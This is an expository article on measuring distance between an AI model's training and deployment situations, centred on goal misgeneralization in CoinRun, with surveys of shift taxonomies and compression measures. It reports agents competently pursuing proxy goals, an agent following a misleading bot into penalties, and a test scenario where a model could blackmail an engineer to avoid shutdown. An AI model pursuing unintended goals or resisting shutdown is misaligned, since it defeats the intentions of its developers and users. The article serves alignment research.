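# Measuring how far a deployment situation lies from an AI model's training

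## Why distance from training matters to a claim about goals

Developers train an AI model on one set of situations and then deploy it in others. Anyone who vouches for the model's conduct, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, has to infer how it will behave in new situations from how it behaved in those it has already encountered. The strength of that inference depends on how different the new situations are, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the difference. This matters most for claims about the model's goals, because a change that looks trivial can alter which goal the model pursues.

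CoinRun is a two-dimensional game with randomly generated levels. The player starts at the left and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn more reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. For the test, the researchers put it at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the hazards capably, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

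In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and got the same result. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average score barely changed, so it had probably been collecting coins only when it ran into them by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they may have kept some tendency to move toward it.

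The *training distribution* is the set of situations in a model's training, together with how often each kind occurred. Its *support* is the set of situations that had any chance of occurring. A level with the coin halfway along could not have occurred in training, so it lay outside the support. The failure became much rarer once a small share of training levels had the coin away from its usual position. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the situations in which the model is used later. A situation is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if it is rare in or absent from the training distribution.

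A level can be unseen without being OOD. Shah and colleagues trained their agents on roughly the first hundred million levels the generator produced and evaluated them on later ones, so the agents had never played any of the test levels. A test level with the coin at the wall is still an ordinary draw from the training distribution.

### Competent failure

Langosco and colleagues formally defined the coin agents' failure as *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward $R$ earns little of that reward after some aspect of its environment changes, because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward $R'$. In CoinRun, the intended goal is to get the coin. Running to the right is a *proxy goal*, an unintended goal that requires nearly the same behaviour in training.

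"Appearing to optimize" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of the agent's recorded path $\tau$. On one explanation the path comes from an agent with a goal; on the other it comes from a "device", a fixed rule for choosing actions with no goal behind it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

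Here $\eta$ is the prior plausibility of each goal $R$ or device $d$. A policy (a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does) misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\rm agt}$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}$ on average over its paths. In a small grid maze, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to the target's old location. It gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculation soon becomes intractable outside toy mazes, and nobody has a good way to set the prior over goals, so in practice people judge by eye whether behaviour looks purposeful.

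Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. They require that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal calls for but behaves in a way that fits another goal and not the intended one. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to do the task well. If the model could not have pursued the intended goal in the new setting, they call the result a capability failure.

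One of their agents shows both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, often in the company of an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as ever but kept following the bot and incurring penalties, even though it could observe its score falling. It ended with a reward far below zero, whereas an agent that stands still in this game usually ends with 0 or 1. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can thus do more damage than one that breaks down, which is why safety researchers treat goal misgeneralization as a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)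 lists it among the ways in which AI systems become misaligned, with the coin as its example.

### What training leaves open

Shah and colleagues explain why nobody could have inferred the agent's goal from its training record. A trained model is a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and training selects parameters by how well $f_\theta$ scores on the training data. Suppose two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well there but behave differently on later data. The training score gives no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, which are tendencies built into its architecture and training method, and on chance factors such as the random values training starts from.

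In CoinRun, an agent that tries to get the coin and an agent that simply runs right earn the same ten points on every training level. The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Training on the same levels had left two parts of one system with different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

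In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns Alice's taste in flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night flying that reproduce her past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In one of two training examples, she chooses a non-stop night flight at cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights score these flights at −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights, score them at 9, 1 and 3. In both training examples, both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice chose, because the dislike of stops decides each choice and the other weights can vary widely without changing it. Given a new list of flights, an assistant with the wrong weights books the one Alice would like least.

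Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument as a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution available for training. If the two goals diverge badly outside those distributions, and the training procedure might return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal where they diverge.

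A person can still defend a claim about goals by appealing to inductive biases. The lemma assumes a training procedure that doesn't favor any agent among those that perform equally well, but real procedures are more likely to produce some of these agents than others. For example, something made running right easier to learn than finding the coin. This defense needs evidence about the biases themselves, which training scores cannot provide when they are the same for both goals.

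Behavioural tests after training have the same difficulty. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a finite set of tests may fail to single out one hypothesis about a model's alignment if some possible hypotheses agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. The solution is to test situations where those hypotheses disagree. One level with a moved coin gives more evidence about the coin agent's goal than a million levels with the coin at the wall. The moved-coin level is a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines shifts from training where such situations are rare to deployment where they are the majority.

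### What a generalization claim asserts

A *generalization claim* is a claim that behaviour seen in one set of situations will also hold in another, named set. AI companies now publish such claims about their own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on staged dilemmas much like those of a test in which the model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Misconduct on that test fell, but results on separate automated audits did not improve. The benefits of training on documents about the model's intended character and on stories of well-behaved AIs did carry over, although the researchers call this material "extremely OOD" (out-of-distribution) relative to their tests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded traits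 such as honesty in realistic conversations. The resulting model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, from a range of evaluations they describe as "progressively more out-of-distribution".

Both results are encouraging, but the announcements describe distance from training only with the adverbs "extremely" and "progressively more", so a reader cannot tell which team's result reached farther from its training data, or in what direction.

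The claim that a model "was tested on new data" is weaker still, as CLIP shows. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was known for handling unfamiliar styles because it did well on sketches and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained one version on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random web images, at least 7.9% of which were drawings, paintings or similar images. On test sets containing only such artwork, the photograph-only version classified 17.8% of images correctly and the other 39.6%. An earlier check had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. But around 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images remained, so that model was tested on new images in a style it had already been trained on.

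A test can also sound far from a model's training when it is close to it. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests in which models predicted properties of materials from a group missing from training, such as all compounds of one chemical element. The models did well on most of them. One such test, on materials with five or more elements, had been used elsewhere as evidence of an emergent ability to generalize, but Li and colleagues found that 92% of its materials lay in regions that the training data already covered. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside those regions, and the predictions for these compounds were nearly worthless.

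How a situation differs from training matters as much as how much it differs. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the split into in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse. If a network learns to recognize forks with three to five tines and is then shown one with six, the new fork's material, overall shape, lighting and viewing angle all fall within what the network has seen. The number of tines does not, and tines are what make the object a fork. The new fork is therefore close to training by almost any average, but far from it on the dimension that matters.

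Such dimensions are hard to list in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. Nobody knows what fraction of these features would change a model's goal if they varied.

### Two changes to one game

Two changes to CoinRun make it possible to compare measures of distance on the same cases. Both are inventions for illustration.

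- **The coin change.** The coin moves from the right-hand wall to a ledge halfway along the level, and all else stays the same. On the screen only two small patches differ: the one the coin left and the one where it now lies. Getting the coin and running right now call for different behaviour.
- **The background change.** A desert replaces the forest behind the level, and the coin stays at the wall. Most pixels differ. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to run right still do exactly the same thing.

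A measure fit for claims about goals should rate the coin change as the larger. Counting changed pixels gives the opposite order. (Whether software that flags unusual inputs would notice the moved coin is a matter for experiment.)

The background change could still cause failures, despite this ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents trained on Atari games systematically failed on recoloured or simplified versions that people handle easily. A desert background might similarly leave the CoinRun agent unable to play. That would be a capability failure, so a measure meant for claims about competence could rightly rate the background change as large.

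The ranking also holds only for this pair of goals. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had become part of what it pursued. If the CoinRun agent had learned to run toward some feature of the forest, the background change would be the one that makes the goals lead to different behaviour.

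Language models can show the same sensitivity to a small change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model taught to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone then raised accuracy from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and cut it from 0.40 to zero under label B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model could still answer them, but training had made it respond as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. The researchers deliberately trained the model to have these two characters, so the experiment shows that a one-letter change can matter this much but doesn't measure how often it does.

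Four kinds of measure are meant to improve on counting pixels. With a task taxonomy, an analyst classifies a change by which parts of the task it alters. Compression-based measures treat two situations as close if a description of one makes the other much shorter to describe. Program-based measures compare the shortest program that solves the old task with the shortest that solves the new one. Representation-based measures compare the lists of numbers that the model computes from each input before producing its output.

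## State the claim and classify the change with a task taxonomy

"The agent generalizes well" is too vague to check. A better claim would be that an agent that collects a coin at the right-hand wall will also collect one anywhere else it can reach. This claim states a behaviour, where it was observed, and where else it should occur, so tests on levels with moved coins could refute it. Writing a claim this precisely involves several choices, and each can change how far deployment seems to lie from training before anyone measures it.

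### What to compare, and with what

An analyst can compare raw inputs (the screens), tasks (the layout, rules and rewards of the levels), solutions (policies that succeed at those tasks) or behaviour (what the model does). In the coin change, the screens are almost identical, and the tasks share their rules and reward but differ in layout. Running right solves the old levels but fails on the new one, whereas seeking the coin solves both. The agent fails because it still runs right, so its behaviour hardly changes. An analyst can therefore learn about goals from comparing behaviour only by also working out what the intended goal requires.

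The *reference set* is the specific training material with which the analyst compares a new situation. Language models usually go through several stages of training: pretraining on a large body of text, fine-tuning on narrower examples, and often reinforcement learning. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of natural language processing research, calls the two stages between which a shift occurs its *locus*. The shift may occur between pretraining and later training, between pretraining and the test, or between the last stage of training and the test. Most of the 619 experiments in the review considered only one stage.

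A situation can be familiar relative to one training stage and new relative to another. When Kutasov and colleagues called their training documents "extremely OOD" relative to their tests, they were comparing the tests with those documents. The pretraining text may well have contained stories much closer to the tests. A claim about competence should consider every stage, because a skill learned in any of them can help. A claim about a goal that came from reinforcement learning also needs a separate comparison with that stage, since a situation common in the pretraining text may never have come up during reinforcement learning.

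The choice matters even in CoinRun. The game is part of Procgen, a suite in which a program generates levels from random numbers called seeds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual protocol, in which researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range of levels the generator can produce. Nearly every test level is new relative to those 200, but support is judged against the generator, which can produce all of them. A good score on new seeds is therefore not evidence about how the agent handles a moved coin, because no seed produces a level with one.

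The claim may also concern one situation or a whole distribution. If one deployment level in ten thousand has a moved coin, the two distributions are almost the same and the agent's average score barely drops, but that one level still lies outside the support of the training distribution. An operator who cares about average performance can compare distributions, but one worried about a single irreversible action has to examine individual situations.

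### New frequencies and new situations

A *density shift* changes how often familiar situations occur, while a *support shift* introduces situations that had no chance of occurring in training. If 1% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels have the coin on a ledge, the change is a density shift. It would be a support shift if the training generator could never put the coin on a ledge. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) formally defines the support of a distribution over inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ as the set $\{(x,y): p(x,y)>0\}$.

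Papers use different names for these changes. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) uses "reweighted" for shifts that leave the support unchanged. *Contextures* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" when the new support lies inside the old one and "domain generalization" when the new support may extend outside it.

A density shift is easier to handle than a support shift because the training data already contain the relevant examples. A developer who knows both distributions can weight each training example by $p_{\rm deploy}(x,y)/p_{\rm train}(x,y)$, so that a level with the coin on a ledge counts fifty times as much as before. Reweighting can't correct a support shift because the new cases have no training examples to weight.

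Mathematical guarantees run into the same limit. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces a number $\rho$ that limits how much more common an event can become between the training distribution $D$ and the test distribution $D'$. For every event $E$ with probability at least $\epsilon$ under $D'$,

$$\Pr_{D}[E]\;\ge\;\rho(\epsilon)\,\Pr_{D'}[E].$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, anything that happens in 5% of deployment must have happened in at least 0.5% of training, so the learner could have encountered it. The paper proves a learning guarantee that holds whenever $\rho$ is above zero. With the coin change, $\rho$ is zero because levels with a moved coin are common in the test but impossible in training. The paper acknowledges that most cases people care about in practice are of this kind.

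Support is easy to establish for a game because anyone can read the code that generates its levels. Natural text and images have no such code, and Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the real difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible. They add that one could even argue that training and test sets practically always differ. "Unsupported" therefore means little unless the claim names a feature, as in "this level is outside the support with respect to the position of the coin."

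Both running examples are support shifts if every training level had a forest and a coin at the wall. If some training levels had a desert, the background change would be only a density shift.

### New to the system, or to its developer too

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes two senses in which a situation can be new. *System-centric* generalization is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. *Developer-aware* generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For example, if an engineer studies a set of images and writes fixed rules for classifying them, the program has learned nothing from the images but the engineer has, so only images from outside that set fairly test the rules.

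Suppose a developer hears about the moved coin and adds a coin detector to the agent. The agent may then succeed on its first moved-coin level, which is new to the agent but not to the developer. That success is evidence of the developer's foresight, but little evidence of how the agent would handle something nobody foresaw. Chollet points out that public benchmarks have a similar weakness, because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Developer-aware generalization matters most for claims about deployment, since developers can test the situations they foresee.

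Chollet also sorts systems by how much novelty they can handle:

- Generalization is absent when nothing is uncertain, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position.
- Local generalization, or robustness, covers new cases from a known distribution after dense sampling, such as telling unseen photos of cats from unseen photos of dogs.
- Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a wide category of tasks without further human help, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can enter any kitchen and make coffee.
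- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

A new CoinRun level with the coin at the wall requires local generalization. The coin change and the background change both go beyond that, because neither comes from the known distribution. But one altered game is far from a broad category of tasks, so both changes fall between local and broad generalization on Chollet's scale. The scale was meant for rating systems, so it is too coarse to rate small changes to one task, though Chollet also offers a formula that compares the programs needed before and after a change.

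### What kind of shift it is

Hupkes and colleagues built their taxonomy, GenBench, from 449 papers on language processing. It describes a test of generalization along five axes:

- Motivation: practical use, comparison with human cognition, fairness, or finding out whether the model learned the intended task.
- Type of generalization: to new combinations of known parts, new grammatical structures, new tasks, new languages or new domains, or robustness to misleading patterns in the training data.
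- Shift type: which part of the probability distribution changes.
- Source: natural data, natural data that the researchers split artificially, a mixture of natural and generated data, or generated data alone.
- Locus: the stages of training and testing between which the shift occurs.

The types of shift are defined by the factorization $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. A *covariate shift* changes the inputs, $p(x)$, but not the correct answer to each input, $p(y\mid x)$. A *label shift* changes only $p(y\mid x)$. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A *full shift* changes both. These terms are not standard, so a reader has to check the formula. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, uses "concept shift" for a change in $p(y\mid x)$ and "label shift" for a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays constant.

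Both changes to CoinRun are covariate shifts if $x$ is the screen and $y$ is the action that the intended goal calls for. A desert background produces new screens without changing the right action. Moving the coin also produces new screens, and the rule for the right action is still "go to the coin".

This result shows that goal misgeneralization can occur without a change in what counts as correct, although it doesn't separate the two cases. Hupkes and colleagues describe language tests made up of distinguishing situations, which are examples researchers choose because a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer on them.

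The type of generalization separates the changes better. The coin's place beside the wall is a misleading pattern, so the coin change tests robustness. The background change is closer to a new domain, GenBench's term for texts that differ in topic or style. But a rater could reasonably say it also tests robustness, since reward had always occurred in the forest too.

GenBench has two more shift types. *Multiple shifts* covers studies that look at several shifts at once, such as one between pretraining and fine-tuning and another between fine-tuning and testing. *Assumed shift* covers studies that claim to test generalization without checking how the test data relate to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues found that the share of studies with an assumed shift had grown, and they suspect the main reason is the use of large, often undisclosed training corpora.

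### Which part of the task changes

Categories from reinforcement learning research fit CoinRun more closely. Kirk and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of levels, each determined by a *context*, which may be a seed or a list of settings. The context can alter the starting state, the dynamics (how the state responds to actions), the observations or the reward. In CoinRun, the coin change alters the starting state and the background change alters the observations.

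Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the state and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics. State and observation changes are often the easiest to build, so a long record of passed tests may mostly cover the changes that were convenient to test.

The taxonomy then classifies a test setting by where it lies relative to the training settings. Suppose an agent trains in some settings with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, and in others with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. Testing it at friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is *interpolation*. Testing it at friction 0.8 and gravity 0.8 is *combinatorial interpolation*, because the agent has experienced each value but never the two together. Testing it at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is *extrapolation*.

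Even with this taxonomy, two careful analysts could classify the same change differently. Kirk and colleagues define combinatorial interpolation by the convex hull of the training settings, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. One of their own examples, friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5, lies outside that hull, although the agent has experienced both values separately.

The survey also gives a rough order of difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered factor, such as friction, is likely the easiest. New combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as a colour scheme, come next, then extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally extrapolation along an unordered one. Placing the coin halfway along the level is extrapolation along an ordered factor, because in training the coin was always at the far end. A desert background is a new value of an unordered factor, so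 it ranks as the harder change. For a claim about whether the agent is pursuing the coin, that ranking should be reversed. The ordering predicts when standard methods will stop performing well, but it is little help in predicting which goal a model will pursue if it stays competent.

The label also depends on how the analyst describes the level. Suppose levels vary in length, with the wall at column 30 in some and column 60 in others. A coin at column 30 in a level whose wall is at column 60 then combines two values that each occurred in training, so the coin change counts as combinatorial interpolation. This description is arguably better because it shows what went wrong. The positions of coin and wall always matched in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that they could differ.

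Procgen's seeds do not let researchers set up such a test directly. Kirk and colleagues criticize environments that can be controlled only through a seed, because measuring generalization along a chosen factor then requires labelling the levels or taking the generator apart. They recommend generated levels with some factors under the researcher's control.

A successor from 2026 makes the list of components more exact. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from one step of interaction, in which the environment is in state $s$, the agent receives observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and the environment moves to state $s'$ and gives reward $r$:

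$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor has its own source of change: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the dynamics and the reward mechanism. A shift occurs only if one of these mechanisms changes. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every screen is different but no shift occurs; changing the rule would cause one. The taxonomy also records whether the change happens between training and deployment, during ongoing use, or both.

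Policy implementation is the category that older schemes lack. A developer may store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, or run the model on different hardware, and either change can alter its choices even in familiar situations. The claim that evidence from the original model applies to the compressed one is also a generalization claim.

Under this scheme, the coin change is a shift in the initial state. The reward mechanism stays the same because touching the coin still earns ten points. The background change is a shift in the observation mechanism if the scenery affects only how the scene looks. If the analyst counts scenery as part of the scene's configuration, both changes are shifts in the initial state and again fall into the same category.

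Wibowo and colleagues also show why comparing raw inputs can mislead. In their example, before the shift, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera reports its side correctly. After the shift, it starts on the left only 30% of the time and its camera swaps left and right. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so the distribution of inputs is unchanged, but after the shift that observation means the agent is on the right. Before the agent starts to move, only a comparison that includes the hidden state, here the agent's true side, would reveal the difference.

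They conclude that a claim of robustness should name the components and the timing that were tested. The ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method was best under every shift, both in published benchmarks and in their own experiments with three learning algorithms in small grid worlds. None of the studies they selected and mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. However, the scheme requires the analyst to know what changed, and identifying the responsible component from odd behaviour remains an open problem.

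### Novelty in the world, on the screen and in the agent

A change can be real without being visible, or visible without mattering. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, handle this with three separate tests. Let $E_t$ be all the world states that the agent has experienced up to time $t$. A new state $\check w$ is a *world novelty* if even the most similar past state differs from it by more than a threshold:

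$$\min_{w\in E_t} D_w(w,\check w)>\delta_w$$

An *observation novelty* meets the same condition with a measure $D_o$ of how different the states look through the agent's sensors and a threshold $\delta_o$. An *agent novelty* occurs when the agent cannot match its observation to any state it recognizes, or when it enters a special state reserved for novel inputs.

An *imperceptible* novelty exists in the world but not in the observations. A *faux* novelty appears in the observations or is registered by the agent, although the world has not changed in any way that matters. An *ignored* novelty is present in the world or the observations, but the agent does not register it. Boult and colleagues also measure regret, the loss from the agent's action compared with the best available action, and call a world novelty *managed* if it causes almost no regret.

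The researchers tested this on CartPole, a simulated cart that an agent pushes left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent predicted the result of each push with an internal model of the physics, which the researchers did not update when they changed the environment. Changing gravity or the pole's length within reasonable limits did not reduce the agent's performance. A steady sideways force did, and the more the force differed from what the agent assumed, the worse it performed. A large change in a physical quantity can therefore be harmless, so the size of a change alone is not enough to predict its effect on performance.

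For CoinRun, the framework can produce the ranking required for a claim about goals. The moved coin is new both in the world and on the screen. An agent that runs past it without registering anything has ignored the novelty and loses the whole reward. The desert is a faux novelty if scenery doesn't count as part of the world that matters to the task. If scenery does count and the agent still plays well, the desert is a managed novelty.

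But this ranking depends on the analyst deciding beforehand that coins matter and scenery does not, because $D_w$ and $D_o$ are relative to a task. Boult and colleagues advise caution here because a novel state may affect a task in unpredictable ways. An analyst can calculate regret without making this decision, but only after the agent has acted, which is too late for a warning.

Their formula for CartPole shows how much depends on the choice of $D$. It compares the observations that follow when two worlds start in the same observed state and the same action is applied in both. This works well for hidden physical quantities such as gravity. But in a version of CoinRun where the screen shows the entire level, the formula would give both changes a distance of zero, because matching the observed states would put the coin and the scenery in the same place in both worlds.

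*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) objects to defining novelty relative to an agent's experience, because researchers could then compare two agents on the "same" novelty only if both had identical experience. It instead defines novelty by the change to the environment, which is sensible for a contest between agents. But a generalization claim is about one model and its own training, so it needs a definition that depends on experience.

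There are also categories for goals, but they cover the goals of other agents. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) sets out a hierarchy from SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on unexpected situations, with one level for new behaviour by external agents and another for their new objectives. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert bot with a misleading one, they introduced new behaviour by an external agent. That label is correct, but it doesn't specify how the change affects the agent that follows the bot.

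### Close on most dimensions, far on one

The fork example shows that the two-way split into in-distribution and OOD hides many differences. Suppose this time that the network learns from forks with three or five tines, under varied lighting and from varied angles. A familiar fork from a new angle within the same range is an ordinary test. A new fork of similar design is technically OOD, but only barely. Many evaluations of AI models are about as demanding as this second test.

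A four-tined fork lies between the training examples, though none has a similar number of tines. A network that has learned that tines and a handle make a fork should recognize it. A six-tined fork lies outside the training range on the dimension that matters, the number of tines, and a network is quite likely to get it wrong. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far from the training examples in several ways at once. The binary label "OOD" covers everything from a fork with a slightly different design to the wooden fork.

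In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the four-tined fork calls for interpolation, the six-tined fork for extrapolation along one ordered factor, and the wooden fork for extrapolation along several factors, at least one of them unordered. The fork example also shows that the factors are not equally important. Both changes to CoinRun resemble the six-tined fork, because the background change is unusual only in its scenery and the coin change only in the distance between the coin and the wall. Only someone who already suspects that the agent might be running right, rather than seeking the coin, knows that the coin change matters more.

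### How much a classification is worth

| Scheme | Coin change | Background change | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density or support | Support shift | Support shift | Tie |
| Degrees of generalization (Chollet) | Beyond local | Beyond local | Tie |
| GenBench shift type (Hupkes and colleagues) | Covariate | Covariate | Tie |
| Order of difficulty (Kirk and colleagues) | Extrapolation, ordered factor | Extrapolation, unordered factor | Background |
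| Changed component (Wibowo and colleagues) | Initial state | Observation mechanism | No ranking |
| Type of novelty (Boult and colleagues) | Ignored, with high regret | Faux or managed | Coin, if the analyst decides that coins matter |

None of these schemes ranks the coin change above the background change without help from someone who knows which goals are in question. But they do show how a situation is new, which a single number cannot do. Most of them need no access to the model, so an outside evaluator can apply them before a test or even before training. They also expose gaps, since an evaluator who reads that a developer varied only the scenery knows that the developer never moved the coin.

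It is unclear how consistently people apply the categories. For GenBench, one annotator labelled each paper on all five axes and a second checked the labels. They discussed disagreements and brought in a third annotator if they could not settle them. Hupkes and colleagues concede that the right category is sometimes debatable, but they do not report an agreement rate.

The nearest available figures on rater agreement come from a different subject, a taxonomy of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety labelled 50 records of unsafe behaviour, using full definitions and rules. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, and equally often for the type of harm. For how the agent failed, the three matched in 70%, 60% and 72% of cases. If trained raters disagree this often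 about records of what an agent did, there is little reason to expect more agreement about whether a desert belongs to the state of a game or to its appearance. A generalization claim that relies on a category should therefore state the rule the analyst used to assign it.

The more basic limitation is that the categories don't measure how large a shift is. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that two shifts of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty and that their taxonomy does not capture this. For example, an agent that runs right will probably still run into the coin if it lies one step from the wall, but will miss it if it lies on a high ledge near the start. Both changes are support shifts and covariate shifts that alter only the initial state.

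## Measure distance by compression

Compression measures how new a situation is, whereas a taxonomy can only name the way in which it is new. The measure is how much more information it takes to describe the new situation once the old one is known. Someone who already has the original CoinRun level needs only one sentence to describe the coin change, but needs a new drawing to describe the desert. The method works on any two files and doesn't require a list of features or access to the model.

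### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A million random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The conditional complexity $K(y\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ given $x$ as input. If $y$ is a copy of $x$ with one small change, $K(y\mid x)$ is small however long the two strings are.

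A program's length depends on the programming language. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, give the standard limit on how much this matters. They fix a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program written for any other machine. For every other machine $F$ there is then a constant $c_F$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$K_U(y\mid x)\;\le\;K_F(y\mid x)+c_F.$$

The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that lets $U$ run programs written for $F$. It hardly matters for long, complicated files. But an interpreter can take thousands of bits, while describing a moved coin takes perhaps a few dozen, so the choice of language can outweigh the small differences that determine which goal an agent pursues. Chollet's generalization difficulty, which compares the programs that solve two tasks, has the same weakness.

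Nobody can compute $K(x)$ in general. Someone could run all possible programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs $x$. That length would eventually reach $K(x)$, but the person could never be sure that it had, because a shorter program might still be running and no general method can tell whether it will ever stop. *The Similarity Metric* (Li, Chen and colleagues) therefore treats $K(x)$ as a lower limit on the size to which any real compression program can reduce $x$.

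### From information distance to a usable formula

Bennett and colleagues define the *information distance* between two strings as the length of the shortest program that turns either one into the other. They prove that, apart from a logarithmic term, it equals the cost of the harder conversion:

$$E(x,y)=\max\{K(y\mid x),\,K(x\mid y)\}.$$

The formula uses a maximum rather than a sum because the two conversions can share a program. For two unrelated random strings of $n$ bits, a third $n$-bit string that marks the positions where they differ can be used to convert either one into the other.

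The information distance is also universal, meaning that it never exceeds any other distance in a broad class by more than a constant. The class consists of distances that a program can approximate from above and that don't place too many objects close to any one object. Counting the pixels that differ between two screens gives a distance of this kind, since a list of the changed pixels is enough to convert one screen into the other. Two screens that differ in few pixels must therefore have a small information distance. This guarantee is attractive to an analyst who doesn't know which features to compare, but it is a problem for claims about goals. The coin change alters few pixels, so even a perfect compressor would rate it as small.

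Length creates another problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two closely related bacteria. The genome of *H. influenzae* has about 1.86 million base pairs and that of *E. coli* about 4.77 million. Producing the longer genome from the shorter takes a long program, so the information distance would sooner pair *H. influenzae* with an unrelated species whose genome happens to be short. They correct for this by dividing by the complexity of the more complex object, which gives the *normalized information distance*:

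$$\mathrm{NID}(x,y)=\frac{\max\{K(x\mid y),\,K(y\mid x)\}}{\max\{K(x),\,K(y)\}}.$$

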